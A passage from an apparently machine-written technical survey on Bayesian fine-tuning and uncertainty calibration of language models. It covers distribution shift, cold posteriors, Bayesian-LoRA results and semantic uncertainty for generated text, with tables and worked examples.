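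The benchmark does not measure selective prediction, so it does not show whether the extra passes improve the ranking of answers by confidence. Its Brier scores give indirect evidence, because they depend on both calibration and ranking. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, averaged over examples, so lower is better. On SLAKE, it was 0.161 for temperature scaling, 0.161 for BLoB and 0.164 for ScalaBL, which gives no sign of an advantage from the extra passes. On the small Winogrande set, BLoB scored better, at 0.341 against 0.366, but it was also slightly more accurate.

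The benchmark also includes no prior on context points, so it does not compare that approach with temperature scaling or the Bayesian adapters. The argument about order does apply to the hospital study by Lechuga López and colleagues, which used a two-class task. Adjusting the temperature could not have changed the ordinary network's selective AUROC there, but adding a constant to the logits could have.

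## Distribution shift, tempered posteriors and generated text

Even perfect tuning would leave three problems. Averaging over the posterior can lower accuracy on shifted inputs. The posteriors that predict best often differ from those given by Bayes' theorem. Finally, most of the evidence comes from classification and multiple-choice tasks, but many fine-tuned language models generate free text.

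### When averaging lowers accuracy

The adapter methods approximate the posterior crudely, but a more accurate approximation can reduce accuracy on shifted images, as Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They sampled from the posterior using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with gradients from the whole dataset, which is very accurate but takes a lot of computation. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, a 20-layer network averaged over these samples was over five points more accurate than a MAP estimate. On heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP estimate.

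The problem comes from weights that the training data do not determine. In MNIST's handwritten digits, many pixels near the border are zero in every training image. A weight that multiplies such a pixel has no effect on the training predictions, so its posterior equals its prior. The MAP estimate sets the weight to the prior's peak, which is zero, while posterior samples give it random values. This difference affects predictions only when a test image has nonzero values at those pixels.

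Suppose a two-class network favors the first class by a logit of $1 - h$, where $h$ is the output of a ReLU unit. The digit contributes nothing to the unit's input, so $h = 0$ and confidence in the first class is 0.73. Fog then raises 100 border pixels from 0 to 0.5. The MAP estimate gives these pixels zero weight, so its confidence doesn't change. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the sampled weights add Gaussian noise to the unit's input, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5^2} = 5$. In half of the samples the noise is negative, so the unit stays off and confidence remains 0.73. In the other half the unit switches on, and confidence averages about 0.20. The overall average is 0.46, so the prediction switches to the second class.

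In a model whose logits are linear in the weights, the random contributions would cancel on average, so averaging would lower a two-class model's confidence without changing its answer. This happened in the two-feature example with Laplace-LoRA, where an undetermined weight usefully lowered confidence on an unknown class. Random weights therefore help when a new feature indicates a new class, but in a nonlinear network they can make a correct answer wrong when the new feature is only fog.

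The argument applies to any linear dependence in the training inputs. If two pixels always have equal values, for example, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST images. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation in the training images harmed the averaged network but not the MAP estimate. With noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust.

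Averaging did not always reduce accuracy. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs from another dataset, STL-10, the averaged networks were more accurate than a single MAP estimate, though less accurate than an ensemble of ten. An ensemble avoids the problem because each member is approximately a MAP estimate.

Izmailov and colleagues' remedy is to give the first layer's weights the prior

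$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\, \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. In a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the standard deviation in the fog example falls from 5 to 0.05, and confidence stays at 0.73. The prior improved accuracy under most of the shifts and often brought the averaged network level with the ensemble. It still did worse than the MAP estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

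This remedy works against the aim of an uncertainty-aware prior. In the two-feature example, it would hold the undetermined weight near zero and leave confidence on the unknown class at 0.96. A designer who expects both fog and new classes cannot get the right behaviour for both by adjusting only the width of this prior.

### How far the problem extends to adapters

Izmailov and colleagues note that weights on inactive units inside a network behave like weights on black pixels. An adapter's matrix $A$ multiplies internal features. If a feature is zero throughout the fine-tuning data, BLoB's objective is optimized when the corresponding entries of $A$ have their full prior variance. A question from another subject may activate the feature, and the adapter then adds noise to the layer's output.

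Three things limit the damage. The frozen weights still process the new feature as they did before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues start BLoB's variances close to zero, so a short training run may end before the variances of unused weights grow to match the prior. With Laplace-LoRA's linear approximation, averaging over the posterior leaves the mean logits unchanged.

An ordinary adapter is also a weaker baseline than a true MAP estimate. Without weight decay, the entries of $A$ for unused features keep their random initial values, so the adapter's response to new features can be random too, and it comes from a single draw instead of an average.

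In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) repeated Yang and colleagues' test with a sparse Gaussian process adapter, fine-tuning Llama2-7B on OpenBookQA and evaluating it on MMLU subjects.

| Subject | Accuracy, ordinary LoRA (%) | Accuracy, BLoB (%) | Accuracy, Bayesian-LoRA (%) | ECE, ordinary LoRA (%) | ECE, temperature scaling (%) | ECE, Bayesian-LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
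| Computer science | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 34.2 | 16.4 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 41.2 | 42.3 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.1 | 20.4 |
| Law | 37.4 | 37.4 | 37.9 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 16.5 |
| Health | 48.3 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 34.2 | 17.4 | 12.9 |

The largest loss of accuracy is 3.7 points, in engineering, much less than the 25 points lost on pixelated images. But both Bayesian methods use rough approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took Izmailov and colleagues several hours on eight GPUs even for small networks. We therefore do not know how an accurate posterior over an adapter would behave, and it might do worse than the approximations.

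### Preparing for shifts by resampling

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the test input $x^*$. Their method is Variational Inference under Distribution Shift (VIDS). With two classes, the prior is

$$p(\theta \mid x_{1:N}, x^*) \propto \prod_{x \in \{x_1, \dots, x_N,\, x^*\}} p(0 \mid x, \theta)\, p(1 \mid x, \theta).$$

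The factor for one input is 0.25 if the model predicts 50:50 and 0.09 if it predicts 90:10, so the prior favours parameters that make the model uncertain about the test input. The factor's negative logarithm is the outlier-exposure penalty multiplied by the number of classes. In effect, the test input serves as its own context point, which avoids a mismatch between the context points and the unfamiliar inputs.

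The prior includes the same factor for every training input, which is harder to justify. In effect, each training example gets one invented label of each class alongside its real label. If a model could set each prediction independently, the posterior density would be proportional to $p^2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the real label. This density is highest at $p = 2/3$, even if the labels contain no errors.

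Computing a new posterior for every test input would be slow, so Slavutsky and Blei train a second network to produce it. This network takes the average features of the training set and the features of the test input, and outputs a Gaussian over the classifier's final layer. The feature extractor stays fixed, so the method could in principle be used with a frozen pretrained model, but the published tests use only small networks.

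The second network needs examples of distribution shift. Slavutsky and Blei create them by drawing small random samples from the training set, because small samples often differ from the full set by chance. The training objective adds up the results over many samples and penalises variation between them.

They prove that, with enough random samples of the training set, at least one will probably be close to the test distribution, provided that every kind of test input occurs somewhere in the training set. But the number of samples required can be enormous. In their tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images were corrupted. A random sample of ten training images contains at least nine corrupted ones about nine times in a billion. Samples with at least five are much more common, at about one in 600, so the method mostly trains on milder shifts.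 Resampling also can't produce an image with a light border pixel if the border is black in every training image.

In all six image tests, VIDS was more accurate than three methods based on distance from the training data. The evidence on calibration, however, comes from a simulation with a gap in the middle of the training inputs, where VIDS had the lowest calibration error.

### Why sharpened posteriors predict better

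Bayes' theorem fixes the relative weight of the prior and the data, but many methods change that weight. ScalaBL multiplies the divergence from the prior by at most 0.1, and the data-emphasised ELBO multiplies the likelihood instead. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) listed earlier examples with weights on the divergence as low as 0.00001. They then tested whether the weighting set by Bayes' theorem gives good predictions when the sampling is accurate.

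A tempered posterior is proportional to $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})^{1/T}$. $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and $T < 1$ gives a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated around the peak. In one set of experiments with a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, averaging predictions over parameters drawn at $T = 1$ gave worse results than a single network trained in the usual way. Accuracy, NLL and ECE all improved at lower temperatures, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the average was better than the single network. For a classifier of film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

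Sharpening the whole posterior and down-weighting the prior have different effects. The earlier coin example had a Beta(3, 3) prior and four tosses, all heads:

| Distribution | Most probable chance of heads | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Whole posterior sharpened, $T = 0.1$ | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Data counted ten times, prior unchanged | 0.95 | 0.04 |

Down-weighting the prior can also preserve uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs that sharpening the whole posterior would remove. In the two-feature example with a prior precision of 0.1, sharpening the whole posterior to $T = 0.1$ raises the averaged confidence on the unknown class from 0.85 to 0.95, because the variance of the undetermined weight falls by a factor of ten. Counting the data ten times leaves the confidence at about 0.85, because the data do not involve that weight and repeating them does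 not reduce its variance.

Wenzel and colleagues found no fault in their sampler large enough to explain the effect. They had more reason to suspect the prior, because a network with weights drawn from a standard Gaussian typically assigned nearly all the training images to the same few classes. But changing the variance of the Gaussian did not remove the effect.

Aitchison proposed that the likelihood gives too little weight to curated labels. Suppose a dataset keeps an image only if three annotators independently agree on its class. If each would choose that class with probability $p$, the probability that all three choose it is $p^3$, so the label's log-likelihood should count three times. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the cold posterior effect. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image, also makes it unclear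 how many times an example should count. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation, data augmentation or the prior alone, so it is unlikely to have a single cause.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, offer a condition that could cover all three. They argue that a poor prior or likelihood makes a cold posterior better only when the ordinary posterior underfits, and that tuning $T$ is a direct way to correct the underfitting. The ordinary ELBO's failure on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images fits their account, though the crude approximation also contributed.

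Fine-tuning might suffer less from a bad prior, because a narrow prior around the pretrained weights favours networks that already make sensible predictions. The evidence is mixed. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, data-dependent priors seem to weaken the cold posterior effect in smaller models but strengthen it in larger ones.

Zhang and colleagues still call cold posteriors fully Bayesian, which is easiest to accept given an independent reason to count the data more heavily, such as agreement between annotators. If a researcher picks the weight that gives the best validation score, the posterior's shape may still show which directions the data determine, but its width depends on the validation set. The resulting probabilities need the same checks as those from temperature scaling, and the chosen weight may not suit shifted data. When Izmailov and colleagues tried $T = 0.01$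 on corrupted MNIST digits, it helped with some kinds of noise, hurt with changes in brightness, and made little difference on average.

### Tokens and meanings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives probability 0.35 to "Canberra", 0.30 to "It is Canberra", 0.25 to "The capital is Canberra" and 0.10 to "Sydney". The three answers that mean Canberra have a total probability of 0.90, although no wording has a probability above 0.35. The entropy is 1.31 over wordings and 0.33 over meanings.

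Token probabilities can also hide uncertainty about meaning. Once a model has written "Syd", it may give "ney" a probability of 0.999, which raises the answer's average token confidence even if "Sydney" is wrong. Zhang and Carlone (2026) note in *FUSE* that invented answers from vision-language models can have high token likelihoods, so their method also measures how much the meaning varies across sampled answers. The method leaves the model's weights fixed, so it does not test Bayesian fine-tuning.

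It is unclear how to extend a prior on context points to generated text. Zero logits at every position would give each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 a probability of 0.00001, so the model would generate nonsense. A useful prior would have to preserve spelling and grammar while spreading probability over different claims, or favour statements of uncertainty. For language, Rudner and colleagues tested their fine-tuning prior on text classification, where this problem does not arise.

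### Bayesian-LoRA on text and mathematics

Lin and colleagues tested next-token prediction on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With two draws, Bayesian-LoRA had a test NLL of 1.66, against 1.75 for ordinary LoRA and 1.70 for dropout. ECE was already low and fell only from 1.48% to 1.41%. On the 5% of tokens where ordinary LoRA was most uncertain, ECE fell from 1.60% to 1.26%, but NLL hardly changed.

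The temperature-scaling baseline looks faulty. It raised validation NLL from 1.76 to 1.78, but a temperature fitted to minimise NLL on that set cannot do worse than a temperature of 1, which leaves NLL unchanged.

For mathematics, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two larger Qwen models on MATH, a set of competition problems. The NLL and ECE below are for the chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads to the answer:

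| Method | NLL, 14B model | ECE, 14B (%) | Answers correct, 14B (%) | NLL, 30B model | ECE, 30B (%) | Answers correct, 30B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.17 | 12.2 | 49.8 | 1.10 | 9.0 | 61.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.96 | 10.7 | 49.9 | 1.02 | 8.9 | 61.7 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.81 | 7.1 | 49.8 | 0.90 | 7.1 | 61.8 |
| BLoB | 1.21 | 8.4 | 47.2 | 0.99 | 7.2 | 60.4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.51 | 5.8 | 51.1 | 0.72 | 6.3 | 61.9 |

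Bayesian-LoRA has the best scores for both models, but the smaller model's baseline seems weak. If the NLL is an average per token, ordinary fine-tuning gave the correct tokens a typical probability of 11%, lower than the 17% on Wikipedia text. Better training settings might have closed much of the gap.

If the ECE is also an average over tokens, it does not show whether a user can trust a solution, because a model can be well calibrated on hundreds of routine words and symbols and still be overconfident at the one step where the argument fails. Judging whether a solution can be trusted would require comparing the model's confidence in its final answers with how often those answers are right.

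### Free-form answers

When the output is a sequence, there is more than one way to average over posterior draws. Suppose one draw always writes "red kite" and another always writes "black swan". Averaging the probabilities of whole sequences gives each answer 0.5. Averaging token by token gives "red" and "black" 0.5 each as the first word, but the second word then comes from the average of both draws' predictions given the first. If the second draw would follow "red" with "swan", then "red swan" has a probability of 0.25, although neither draw would write it on its own.

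*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of averaging with posteriors learned by variational inference. The method generates several candidate answers and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. If the similarity score recognises paraphrases, different wordings of "Canberra" count as similar. If the candidates have little in common, the model can decline to answer.

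They report that including uncertainty about the weights improved the output and reduced invented content, both in fine-tuning and in training from scratch. The benefit grew with the diversity of the models' predictions and with the number of models, but more models also require more computation. With four models and ten candidates from each, comparing every pair takes 1,600 similarity calculations, or 400 if candidates are compared only within the same model.

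In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) compared a Bayesian adapter with other methods on open-ended questions. They trained several LoRA adapters, grouped the generated answers by meaning and recorded the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gave each meaning. The system gives a single answer only if one meaning's lowest probability exceeds every rival's highest. For example, it answers Canberra if the range is 0.55 to 0.80 for Canberra and 0.15 to 0.35 for Sydney, but returns both if the ranges are 0.30 to 0.80 and 0.15 to 0.60.

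They tested models with seven to nine billion parameters on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and on TriviaQA with supporting text. They compared their method with Laplace-LoRA and with semantic entropy, which samples answers from one model and measures the entropy over their meanings. When the methods answered the same share of questions, theirs was more accurate than both, by up to 19 points on CoQA and 9.5 on TriviaQA.

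These are the largest gains, not the averages. They are not specific evidence for Bayesian inference, because the adapters differ in rank, learning rate and training sample but are not drawn from a posterior. The gain over Laplace-LoRA could come from more varied adapters or from grouping answers by meaning. Applying the same grouping to draws from a Bayesian adapter would separate these explanations.

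### Model size and access to weights

The largest models in these tests of Bayesian adapters have about 30 billion parameters. Samplawski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B for ScalaBL. Lin and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only about 3 billion parameters for each token. In Lin and colleagues' mathematics test, Bayesian-LoRA reduced ECE by 52% in the 14-billion-parameter model and 29% in the larger one. Two models from different generations are not enough to establish a trend, but larger models also needed less correction in Samplawski and colleagues' benchmark.

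Sampling also takes more compute for free text, because the model needs several passes for every token rather than for a single answer letter. Lin and colleagues found that inference took 1.5 times as long with two draws as with ordinary LoRA, and 2.8 times as long with four.

Most of these methods require access to the model's weights, but many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text, sometimes without token probabilities. Daheim and colleagues' whole-sequence method still works with such models, and they used it to combine answers from several of them. However, disagreement between separately built models also reflects their different designs and pretraining data, so it does not measure the uncertainty that remains after fine-tuning on a particular dataset. If a provider offers fine-tuning, a customer could pay for several runs on the same data with different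 random seeds and compare the answers.
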